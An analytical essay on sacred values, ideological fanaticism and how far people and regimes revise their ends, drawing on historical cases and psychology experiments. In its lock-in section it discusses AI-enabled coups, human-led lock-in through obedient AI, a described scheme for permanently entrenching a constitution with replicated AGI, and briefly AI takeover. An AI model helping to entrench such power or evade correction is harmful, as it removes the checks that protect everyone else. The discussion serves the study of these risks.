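# Sacred Values, Ideological Fanaticism and the Limits of Human Openness to Revision

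## What does it mean to be open to revision, and why does AI raise the stakes?

Revisability is how readily a person, movement or regime changes its commitments in response to evidence, argument or experience. It varies as much between one person's commitments as it does between people. Someone who would switch banks for a slightly better interest rate may refuse to renounce their religion for any sum. Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder refuses to trade it for ordinary goods such as money. Ideological fanaticism goes further, combining dogmatic certainty with hatred of an out-group and a willingness to use any means for the cause.

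Researchers in several fields study how far such commitments can shift. Psychologists run experiments on sacred values, sociologists have followed groups whose prophecies failed, historians have traced what revolutionaries did once in power, and others interview people who left extremist movements. More recently, people who think about the long-term effects of AI have taken an interest. If AI allowed a small group to rule with little help from others, that group's willingness to change course could matter a great deal for a very long time.

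### Facts, means and ends

A campaigner who wants a sober and godly society might support prohibition, believing that a ban on alcohol would bring it about. The campaigner could revise a belief about facts (that bans stop people drinking), a choice of means (the ban), or an ultimate end (the sober and godly society). Evidence of widespread bootlegging might change the belief, and the campaigner might then support a heavy tax instead of the ban while still pursuing the same end.

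Governments show the same layering. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) examined economic policymaking in Britain and distinguished three orders of change. In a first-order change, officials adjust the settings of their existing instruments, for example by raising an interest rate. In a second-order change, they also replace the instruments but keep the same overall goals. In a third-order change, they alter the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals, which Hall observed happens "relatively rarely". The goals were fairly modest ones, such as low inflation and full employment, and nobody had to lose a faith to reorder them. So goals seem to change less often than methods even where few people hold the goals sacred, which is a reason not to read too much into the stubbornness of zealots.

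Ends should be harder to change than factual beliefs or methods, because an observation can contradict a belief and a failure can discredit a method, but no observation contradicts an end as directly. Still, ends aren't fully separate from beliefs and means. Many ends rest on factual beliefs, so a person who wants to impose God's law has much less reason to want it after ceasing to believe in God. Means can also become ends, as when a party first seeks a monopoly of power to carry out its programme and later defends the monopoly for its own sake.

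### Persons, traditions and regimes

Revision also happens at different levels. A person revises by coming to believe or want something else. A tradition or movement revises when its members come to teach something different, which can happen without any individual changing their mind, because the old die and the young learn a new version. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) recalls a view associated with the physicist Max Planck that science usually progresses because new generations replace older ones, and rarely because older scientists change their minds. He suggests that moral progress may work the same way. A regime revises when its laws, policies or official purposes change.

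What happens at one level is poor evidence about another. A regime can keep enforcing a doctrine that many of its own officials have privately stopped believing. A member of a movement can change their mind completely and leave, and the movement may become more rigid because it has lost a doubter.

### Change of mind, retreat and replacement

When a government abandons a policy, at least three different things may have happened. The people in charge may have changed their minds, so that they would keep to the new course even if all pressure on them vanished. They may have retreated, still wanting what they always wanted, while pressure keeps them from pursuing it for now. Or other people, with other commitments, may have replaced them. All of these can produce the same decree. The most useful test is what the rulers would do if the pressure lifted, but usually nobody knows the answer until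 that happens.

Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist economics is partly a case of replacement. Keynesian governments used spending and taxation to keep employment high, while monetarists prioritized restraining inflation by controlling the money supply. Hall found that a conventional model of social learning, which treats the state as largely autonomous from social pressures, fitted some policy changes well but not this one. The state changed its goals partly because of a wider public debate tied to electoral competition.

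Scholars of foreign policy have the same difficulty with the word "learning". In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) asked whether political leaders learn from history, and noted how many had invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Truman invoked them over Korea, Eden over Suez, Kennedy over the Cuban missiles, Johnson over Vietnam and Bush over the Persian Gulf. These leaders applied one lesson to five different crises across four decades. It may have shaped their decisions, but it may also have given them a respectable justification for what they would have done anyway.

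The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified five ways that researchers on American and Soviet policy used the word "learning", some of them incompatible. In the neorealist usage, a state learns when it adjusts to the rewards and penalties around it, so a forced retreat counts even if its leaders' beliefs stay the same. The belief-system usage requires those beliefs to change. The cognitive-structural usage requires more complex thinking, and the organisational and cultural usage requires change in institutions and shared assumptions. In the efficiency usage, learning means matching means to ends more effectively, which need not be admirable. A regime that found a cheaper way to deport a minority would have learned something in this sense. Anyone who reports that a revolutionary government "learned from experience" therefore needs to specify what changed.

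### Lenin's New Economic Policy

Soviet Russia in 1921 is a clear example of retreat. During the civil war the Bolsheviks had requisitioned food from the peasants and taken over the running of industry, large and small. By early 1921 people were leaving the cities, workers were striking, peasants were restive and the garrison on Kronstadt Island was in open rebellion. Lenin reversed direction with the New Economic Policy, whose main steps Siegelbaum describes in *Lenin Introduces NEP*. Peasants now paid a tax in kind, set well below the old requisition quotas, and could sell their surplus on the open market. The state soon denationalised small industry and services but kept large industry, banking and foreign trade.

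In *The New Economic Policy And The Tasks Of The Political Education Departments*, Lenin (1921) admitted to party educators that it had been a mistake to go straight to communist production and distribution. He said the leadership had assumed that requisitioning would bring in enough grain to supply the factories, and that the result was a worse defeat than any the White generals had inflicted. This was a real revision of a factual belief, and it led the party to change its means. Since the "frontal attack" had failed, the party would try "a flanking movement" toward the same end, a communist society.

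Five months later, in March 1922, Lenin told the Bolshevik party that the retreat had served its purpose and would stop. In the speech, published later as *Eleventh Congress Of The R.C.P.(B.)* (Lenin, 1925), he said the party had given ground "without losing our main and fundamental positions" and would now regroup and advance again with the peasants, much more slowly. He was proud of this flexibility, and said that a willingness to begin again many times would show that the party was "not bound by prejudice". The Mensheviks, the rival socialists, were pointing out that they had recommended a retreat earlier, and Lenin said in the same speech that the revolutionary courts must pass the death sentence for public displays of Menshevism. The Bolsheviks had adopted much of their critics' practical conclusion because their own policy had failed, but they threatened to shoot the critics for mentioning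 it and did not want anyone to think that argument had persuaded them.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether the New Economic Policy was an evolution or a tactic. Lenin told the congress that a group of émigrés, some of them former ministers in a White government, had raised this question. The historical record doesn't fully settle it. As Siegelbaum notes, Lenin insisted that the party pursue the policy "seriously and for a long time", and by 1926–27 most economic indices were at or near their pre-war levels. Stalin's triumph over his rivals and the turn to forced industrialisation then ended the policy by 1929. The reversal shows how easily a party can undo a change of methods when it has never given up its original goal, although it can't show what Lenin, who died in 1924, would have done.

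### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change some values or institutions any longer, or only with great difficulty, though definitions vary. The essay *Weak point in most important century* uses the term for cases where things such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate are fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. One definition collected in *What is lock-in* requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time.

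MacAskill objects that the term "lock-in" suggests a condition people cannot escape, whereas in some of the central cases the rulers could change their views and alter society but won't. He therefore favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which lock-in happens when uncertainty about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out shrinks a great deal, which makes lock-in a matter of degree. If a society stays fixed only because its rulers decline to change it, its future depends on their willingness to revise their views, and the psychology of conviction becomes relevant to forecasts about AI.

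Human-led lock-in is lock-in brought about by people who control obedient AI systems, rather than by AI systems that act on their own goals. The AI works as intended, so the danger comes from the goals of the people in control.

An ordinary dictator needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to fire when ordered, police have to make arrests, officials have to collect taxes, and engineers have to keep the power on. Even a much-feared ruler has to pay, persuade or frighten these people, and has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. If AI systems and robots did the same work and reliably obeyed, a handful of people could rule with little cooperation from anyone else. They might also gain power through an AI-enabled coup, in which AI does work that once needed many willing people. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model,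 argues that stronger AI shrinks the "minimum viable coalition" for targeted political disruption. Disrupting a government is much easier than running a country, so this argument supports only the early part of the scenario.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several locations so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all, and would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning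 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court. The scheme assumes that developers can build AGI and make it reliably do what its owners want. If they can build it but can't control it, the main worry becomes an AI takeover instead.

### What has corrected rulers so far

Past rulers who would not correct themselves have still faced four corrections from outside:

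- rivals
- subordinates who refuse
- visible failure
- death

These all work by forcing a ruler to retreat or by getting the ruler replaced, and neither requires the ruler to have a change of mind. Without them, a society under such a ruler would have to rely on the ruler's own willingness to reconsider. That is why powerful people's openness to revision matters more in a world with advanced AI than it did in 1921.

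The worry about fanaticism and AI then takes the form of an argument with three premises:

1. The people likeliest to seize AI-enabled power are unusually committed or unusually ruthless.
2. Such people rarely revise their ultimate ends.
3. Advanced AI would weaken the outside corrections.

If all three hold, the ends of whoever seized power would probably persist, however bad they were and whatever anyone later learned.

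"Committed or ruthless" covers two different kinds of people. An ideologue seeks power mainly to realise a doctrine, while an opportunist mainly wants power or its rewards. MacAskill expects would-be global dictators to be more likely than most people to show sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Those traits are signs of ruthlessness, and people who have them may or may not believe in a doctrine. Ideologues and opportunists would be rigid about different things, since an opportunist might drop an official doctrine overnight and still never give up power.

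The claim that zealots rarely revise their ends is comparative. Most people seldom change their deepest aims, so supporting the claim requires showing that zealots change theirs even less often than whoever might otherwise hold power. Great flexibility about means, such as Lenin's, is not evidence against the claim.

AI could weaken outside corrections without abolishing them, and it is unclear how much of them would have to remain. MacAskill grants that even a global dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on their values, but he thinks extensive reflection is less likely under those conditions. Moral progress often depends on open debate and on social pressure to answer one's opponents. A dictator would not feel that pressure and could avoid hearing opposing views altogether.

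## What makes a value sacred, and can it be traded?

Researchers discovered sacred values by accident, while trying to put a price on nature. Governments wanted to know how much to spend on protecting a lake, or how much an oil company should pay for ruining a beach. These things had no market price, so researchers used questionnaires to ask what people would pay to save a lake, or how large a tax cut would make up for losing a nature reserve. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, explains why the answers were too incoherent to guide policy. People would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one, and some said no amount of money would be enough, because they saw the offer as a bribe.

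### Definitions and measurement

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, defined protected values as those that "resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic values". They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as about its results. In five studies, five other features tended to accompany resistance to trade-offs:

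- Quantity insensitivity: destroying a small forest seems as bad as destroying a large one.
- Agent relativity: the rule binds the person who holds it, whatever others do.
- Moral obligation: the rule seems to hold regardless of what anyone thinks of it.
- Anger at the thought of making the trade.
- Denial, through wishful thinking, that anyone needs to make the trade at all.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, illustrate agent relativity with shares in a company that destroys forests. People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy the shares, even if someone else will buy them instead and the forests will fare no better.

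In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as any value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or exchanging it for them. It need not be religious, and their examples include racial equality and the autonomy of the individual. They add that the definition covers what a community professes, which its members' choices may not match.

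To find out who holds such a value, Baron and his collaborators describe an action, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and offer three answers. Participants can say that they don't oppose it, that large enough benefits would make it acceptable, or that it is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Anyone who picks the last answer counts as holding a protected value. In a study by Iliev and colleagues, about a third of the Northwestern University undergraduates questioned gave that answer about abortion. Other researchers treat this as a matter of degree and ask people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with several statements about refusing to sacrifice the value. Both methods rely on self-report, and participants give up nothing by choosing the absolute answer.

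### Outrage, cleansing and the limits of reality

In his sacred value protection model, Tetlock describes people as amateur theologians who try to keep themselves and their community free of moral contamination. Psychologists often describe people instead as amateur scientists looking for the truth, or amateur economists looking for the best deal. Tetlock's model has three parts.

People who see someone contemplate a forbidden trade respond with moral outrage. They think badly of that person's character, feel anger and contempt, and want to punish both the offender and anyone who lets the offender off. Even someone who briefly considers a forbidden trade before rejecting it feels tainted and engages in moral cleansing, trying to reaffirm their loyalty to the community's values. But resources are scarce, so people can't avoid such trades altogether, and Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*,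 found that they often go along with one if somebody describes it in more acceptable terms.

Tetlock and colleagues tested the first two parts on 127 undergraduates from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine trade-offs, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including selling votes, organs and adoption rights for orphans. The taboo trades scored an average of 4.48 on an index of outrage, against 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo trades, while socialists objected more than the other groups even to the routine ones.

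To measure cleansing, the researchers invited the students to help fight a fictitious ballot proposition that would legalise buying and selling adoption rights. Liberals who had just read about the taboo trades rated their willingness at 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for liberals who were invited before reading about them. Conservatives showed a similar gap, while libertarians and Marxists showed almost none. The students may have felt tainted, as the model predicts, but the researchers acknowledge that reading about a market in babies may simply have made the threat seem more real.

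A second experiment, with 228 participants, concerned a hospital administrator called Robert. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver available for transplant and had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy. The researchers also varied whether he decided easily or after long thought, and which option he chose.

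When Robert faced the taboo choice and quickly saved Johnny, he provoked very little outrage (1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7). Outrage rose to 3.43 when he thought long and hard before saving Johnny, and was highest, at 5.71, when he thought long and hard and then kept the money for the hospital. In the tragic choice, deliberation reduced outrage, which averaged 3.18 when he agonised and 4.37 when he decided quickly, whichever boy he saved.

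People disapproved of hesitation over a taboo trade-off even when it led to the decision they favoured. Reconsidering a commitment in public looks much like Robert's hesitation, so a community that reacts this way will think less of a member who openly weighs a sacred doctrine, even if they end up reaffirming it. Doubters therefore have good reason to keep quiet, and the others seldom hear the case for change.

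People seem to experience their own choices in a similar way. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave students in Zurich hypothetical routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs. In the first of two experiments, the students rated taboo trade-offs as easier than routine ones (2.34 against 2.89 out of 7 for difficulty) but slightly more unpleasant, and tragic trade-offs as much harder (5.25) and the most distressing. The second experiment reproduced the pattern for difficulty, but taboo and routine trade-offs no longer differed significantly in unpleasantness. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut that settles the matter without any weighing. Their scenarios may exaggerate this effect. In one, students chose between flood defences and a facelift for the village square, which is an easy choice for most people whether or not they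 hold anything sacred.

### Offering money for peace

Johnny and Robert were fictional, and the participants had nothing at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied the same question by surveying people living amid a war over things they hold sacred: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

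All the participants opposed the compromises, but some opposed them absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. More than 80% of the refugees took the same view of the Palestinian right of return, and 54% of the students treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred. The researchers called these people moral absolutists and compared them with the other participants.

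Each participant read one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. One deal contained only the painful compromise. Another added a practical benefit, often money, and another added a symbolic concession by the other side. Three of the six sets of deals ran roughly as follows:

| Participants | Painful compromise | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
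| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |

When the deal included a benefit, the non-absolutists responded as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violence, while the absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half. They had a similar effect on the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack, and they reduced intense support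 for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters.

Ginges and colleagues argue that offers of money backfire because people think it is wrong to measure sacred things on an ordinary scale. Offering money for the land treats it as something with a price, which is already offensive, and a bigger offer makes the offence more obvious. The other side can avoid this by giving up something sacred of its own. The exchange is then closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one, and the losses seem fairer.

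The researchers took steps to rule out another explanation, that the concessions made the deals better in practice. For example, under the deal for settlers, Israel would already absorb no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation had no practical effect. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully.

Dislike of bribery can't fully explain the absolutists' reaction, because they also reacted badly in the two of the six sets where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without fear of attack. Practical inducements in general seem to have offended them.

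A concession made the absolutists less hostile, but this falls far short of giving up the value, and the survey can't show what they would do if their leaders signed a real treaty. Politicians on both sides talked in similar terms, though each wanted the other side to make the symbolic move first. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, and that the two sides could then discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

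Ginges and Atran found the same backfire effect among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, who became less willing to compromise over sharia when offered a material incentive. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about giving up their country's nuclear programme. Some answered that Iran shouldn't do so "no matter how great the cost". Half the participants then read about a deal in which the United States would cut military aid to Israel in return, and half read about the same deal with $40 billion for Iran added. Those who held the programme sacred were angrier about the deal with the money and supported it less. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a value can become sacred within decades, without a basis in scripture or ancient history.

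### Selling a belief for real money

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered 43 adults real money to disavow their own answers. Participants first chose between opposing statements about themselves, on questions ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they believed in God or would kill an innocent person. They could then auction any answer by naming a price between $1 and $100. If a dice roll exceeded the price, the answer sold, and the participant had to sign a document stating the opposite. They could also keep an answer out of the auction, and the researchers classed these answers as sacred. The average participant offered about 59% of their answers for sale. One offered only 8%, and at least one offered all of them.

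Before the auction, 32 of the participants read the statements in a brain scanner. Statements about values that they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier research had linked to judgments of right and wrong, and in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which it had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by looking up a rule, without calculating costs and benefits. When participants answered the same questions 6 to 14 months later, they stood by 96.4% of their sacred choices, a significantly higher share than for their other choices. They explained 73% of the sacred choices in terms of right and wrong, compared with 28% of the choices they had been willing to sell.

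The stability of the answers is more convincing than the brain scans, since a brain region can do several jobs and its activity is only indirect evidence of how someone reasons. The $100 ceiling is another weakness, because someone who refused $100 to deny God on paper might have accepted $100,000. The researchers concede that some people may have opted out because the offer was too low. For every pair of statements, a larger share of people put a price on their answer than had said, hypothetically, that they would take money to change their actual behaviour. This doesn't prove that people overstate their integrity, since signing a false statement is a smaller commitment than living by one, but it leaves open how large an offer people would have refused to keep their sacred answers.

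### Why nobody follows a strict priority rule

If a value had infinite worth, its holder would have to prefer any gain in it, however tiny, to any amount of an ordinary good. Ordinary goods would matter only when two options were exactly equal in the sacred value. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

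Suppose a mother holds her child's life sacred in this sense and owns £200,000. A company offers her a device that raises the child's chance of reaching adulthood by one in a billion, at a price of £200,000. If *p* is the child's present chance, she must choose between these options:

- keep the money: (*p*, £200,000)
- buy the device: (*p* + 0.000000001, £0)

Under the strict rule, she must buy because the second option has the higher first entry, and the other entries matter only in a tie. A mother who valued the child's life at a finite sum, even £1 billion, would pay at most £1 for the device, because £1 billion × 0.000000001 = £1. The mother with the strict rule would hand over everything, and would then have to give up all her future wages for the next improvement of the same size. Money would affect her choice only when the first entries tied, which would rarely happen because there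 is nearly always another precaution to buy.

Nobody lives as if one value outweighed everything else. Iliev and colleagues remark that even a devoted parent presumably wouldn't break into a closed drugstore, and risk jail, to get a thermometer for a child who might have a fever. Baron and Leshner point out that people who say they would never trade life for money will still cross a street, at some risk of death, to collect a large cheque.

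A defender of absolute values can reply that a sacred value is a prohibition, which people can respect without maximising anything. Someone can obey "Never sell your child" and still spend all their money on other things. This reply fits Baron and Spranca's view that protected values are rules about action, and it disposes of the device. But the difficulty returns when risk is involved. Anyone who drives a car accepts a small chance of killing somebody, so a driver who absolutely forbids killing has to decide how small the chance must be. Picking a figure means accepting a trade-off between lives and convenience. Two prohibitions can also conflict, and then their holder has to break one.

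### How firm are sacred values in practice?

Nobody can honour an infinite value consistently, so people who profess one must be making exceptions. Baron and Leshner looked for these exceptions by reading 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as building a dam that threatened many fish with extinction, or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, 57% of the answers were absolute refusals. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. They did so for about half of the refusals, but withdrew only about 10% of them. In a later experiment, some participants looked for counterexamples to half of the items. Their absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items but stayed about the same on the rest, so the exercise didn't make them more flexible in general.

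When harm was unlikely, people were also more willing to compromise on protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held". In another of these experiments, participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, for instance by driving a wild plant to extinction. Even when they had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm at all, they approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. If the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it about 8% of the time.

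That phrase slightly overstates their evidence, because most of the refusals held up when challenged. The participants were also mostly students paid a few dollars to answer questions about subjects such as tuna fishing, which few of them had built their lives around. Ginges and colleagues similarly criticize laboratory work on sacred values for relying mainly on North American undergraduates and unrealistic scenarios.

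Reframing can move people further. According to Iliev and colleagues, Tetlock told people who firmly opposed a market in body organs that the law would permit sales only to save lives that would otherwise be lost. He added that the poor would get help to buy transplants and would be protected from having to sell their own organs out of need. Forty per cent of those who had held the ban sacred then changed their minds. The first condition turned a taboo trade-off (organs for money) into a tragic one (one sacred value against another). Those who changed their minds may have kept their underlying value, the protection of human life, and revised only their view of what it required. Religious authorities use the same kind of reframing on a larger scale.

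Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) argue in *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* that many values people call priceless are pseudo-sacred, meaning that people will trade them once refusing requires a large enough sacrifice. Most studies had used low stakes, where people lose little by deferring to a sacred value. As the stakes rise, deference has to decline, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. A health service that rejects a costly treatment has put an implicit price on the lives it might have saved. Politicians have an incentive to hide such prices and to blame their opponents for setting them.

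This argument is sound for budgets, but it applies less well to a value that someone can honour by refusing to sign something. The absolutist settlers and refugees also had a lot at stake, and a larger offer made them less willing to make a deal.

Some laboratory evidence also points the other way. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected people with few protected values and had no effect on those with strong ones. They also found that people with protected values tended to prefer acting, whereas Baron's group had found them reluctant to act. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports the usual indifference to quantity with one method of questioning but not another. Iliev and colleagues think attention explains much of this,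 because people with sacred values care about both acts and consequences, and the question draws their attention to one or the other.

In *The Cost of Conviction* (2025), the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman argues that sacred values appeal to people because they remove the need for trade-offs, often the hardest part of a decision. A teetotaller, for example, never has to ask whether they have had enough to drink. *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, an article Sloman adapted from the book, describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who showed students either absolutist or consequence-based rhetoric on issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. The absolutist rhetoric did not change their opinions, but it made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for normal democratic politics. Sloman recommends discussing consequences instead, since opponents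 often want the same ones, such as fewer murders.

The settlers' and refugees' anger at practical benefits doesn't count against this advice, because those benefits were offered in exchange for giving up something sacred. Two people comparing murder rates haven't proposed such an exchange.

Researchers still dispute how much room sacred values leave for ordinary bargaining. *What Sustains Wars*, a review published in 2025, warns that material incentives could well backfire with devoted adversaries and that business-like negotiations would likely fail. In the same year, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reported a survey in which representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals brought tangible daily benefits, such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites, but also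 included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The two findings are compatible because a population can favour a deal overall while a minority of absolutists finds it intolerable, and a fairly small minority can wreck a peace agreement through violence.

Evidence about the most committed people is scarcer. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports a 2019 study of 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, whose sacred values were still largely the same six months later. Several brain regions associated with deliberation were less active when the participants considered those values than when they considered others. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that the researchers behind this work selected participants for their extremity, so the results may not apply to anyone else. Conversely, an experiment on people who disliked organ markets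 is poor evidence of how a committed militant would respond to a reframing.

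## What turns a believer into someone who will kill or die for a cause?

Many people hold sacred values, but very few kill or die for them. Eric Hoffer's *The True Believer* (1951) offers an influential explanation of why some do. He thought that mass movements attract frustrated people who want to escape a self they dislike, and that faith in a cause makes up for their lost faith in themselves. On this view the content of the cause matters little, so he expected a fanatical communist to convert to fascism or Catholicism more easily than to become a moderate.

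In *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), the psychologist Milton Rokeach described dogmatism as a closed way of holding beliefs, whatever the beliefs are, and designed a questionnaire to detect it on the left as well as the right.

Later researchers have kept the ideas that movements meet a personal need and that fanatics with opposite creeds have a lot in common. They have mostly dropped Hoffer's claim that one cause will do as well as another, because committed militants care a good deal about the content of their cause. They also pay more attention to groups and circumstances than to personality.

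### How a preference becomes worth dying for

The anthropologist Scott Atran and his collaborators use the term "devoted actor" for someone who will make extreme sacrifices for a sacred value shared with a group that has become part of their identity. In their account, a group comes to treat some preference as sacred, often because outsiders threaten it, and members' identities fuse with the group. After both changes, members' willingness to sacrifice no longer depends much on what they will lose or achieve by it.

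Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), in *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, examined the first step, in which ordinary things become sacred. They suspected that ritual causes this, as when Gandhi turned salt into a sacred cause in the campaign against British rule. They asked 334 Americans how often they prayed and attended services, and counted how many of 31 positions each person would refuse to switch for money. People who took part in more ritual held more sacred values, even on subjects unrelated to religion. But the correlation was 0.10, so ritual accounted for about 1% of the variation. A dislike of ambiguity, which resembles Rokeach's closed mind, did not predict sacred values.

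In a second study, 56 people in New York answered questions about their religious practice either before or after a questionnaire on 20 moral and political positions. Those who answered the religious questions first treated an average of 15.85 positions as sacred, compared with 13.50 for the others. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

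The third study also measured perceived threat. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers repeatedly asked young Palestinians how often they prayed and went to mosque, and whether Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In 2011 they asked the same people about East Jerusalem, the right of return and refusing to recognize Israel. Ritual and perceived threat together predicted who treated the first two as sacred, but not the third. At least 84% of participants treated each issue as sacred, and the researchers measured this only once, so they could not observe a preference becoming sacred. The evidence for this first step is therefore fairly thin. Sheikh and colleagues add that nobody yet knew how values lose their sacredness, a gap that matters more for whether people can revise them.

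Identity fusion, the second ingredient, is a feeling of oneness with a group in which personal and group identity reinforce each other. Researchers measure it by showing people a small circle for the self and a large one for the group, and asking them to choose the overlap that fits. Those who place themselves wholly inside the group count as fused. The fusion that people gain by suffering together can wear off, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates, although psychologists often describe a fused person's sense of responsibility to the group as nearly irreversible.

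*What Sustains Wars*, a review by Atran, reports several surveys in which holding a value sacred and fusing with a group had the largest effect in combination. In 2014, researchers surveyed residents of two Moroccan neighbourhoods where many young men had joined militant groups. Only those who held sharia sacred and had fused with a family-like group of comrades were more willing than not to make serious sacrifices for it. In Spain, 12% of participants qualified as devoted actors for democracy, and only after researchers had reminded them of terrorism. In Taiwan in 2025 the figure was 49%, though that sample consisted of reservists, first responders and others likely to deal with an invasion. Devoted actors are therefore not always extremists, and a sense of danger may produce many more of them.

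### Fighters in Iraq, prisoners in Spain

Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2017) examined these ideas among frontline fighters in Iraq in *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*. Their fieldwork, which continued until 2018, covered Islamic State fighters, Kurdish militants of the Marxist-Leninist PKK, Kurdish Peshmerga, Sunni militiamen and Iraqi army soldiers. According to *What Sustains Wars*, the fighters most willing to die had fused with their comrades, held sacred values, and thought spiritual strength more important than weapons and numbers. The researchers asked fighters to show each side's strength by resizing pictures of bodies on a tablet. Islamic State and PKK fighters threw the tablets down and said that physical strength was irrelevant.

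Only the secular PKK fighters were as willing to make sacrifices as Islamic State fighters. The researchers checked what fighters told them against casualties and time at the front, so the finding doesn't rest on self-report alone. When asked what they would do if their family or group abandoned the sacred value, the most devoted said they would keep the value and reject the group.

*Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, a study in Spanish prisons, found something similar. Jihadists were more willing than other prisoners to make sacrifices for both their group and their most cherished value, and only they would sacrifice more for the value than for the group. Jihadists reported that their attachment to both had held up since sentencing, nearly five years earlier on average, while gang members reported that theirs had weakened.

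These results are evidence against Hoffer's claim that causes are interchangeable. They also fit poorly with Atran's earlier conclusion that people almost never kill and die for a cause alone, but for each other. People may join mainly because of their comrades and stay mainly because of the cause, though a survey of people who are already committed can't establish that order. Interviews at the front also often miss fighters who have lost faith, because they have already left. Atran also says that the framework does not directly try to explain leaders' decisions, so it is weaker evidence about leaders than about fighters.

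### Brain scans and the opinions of peers

Two imaging studies in Barcelona looked for signs that people stop weighing what they might lose when a sacred value is at stake. For *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) surveyed 535 young men of Moroccan origin. About half said they would defend, or help defend, values that jihadist groups promote, and 38 of these agreed to a brain scan. The men scanned were sympathisers at most, and their average endorsement of militant jihad was 3.35 out of 7.

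Before the scan, each man played a two-minute online ball game with three players who had Spanish names but were controlled by the program. Half the men got the ball only twice in 30 throws. Afterwards, these excluded men were more willing to fight and die for values they did not hold sacred, while their willingness to do so for sacred values stayed about the same. Pretus and colleagues conclude that exclusion partly "sacralized" ordinary values. But being more willing to fight for a value is different from holding it sacred, and among the 27 men retested, those who had been excluded did not reclassify significantly more values as sacred than the others did.

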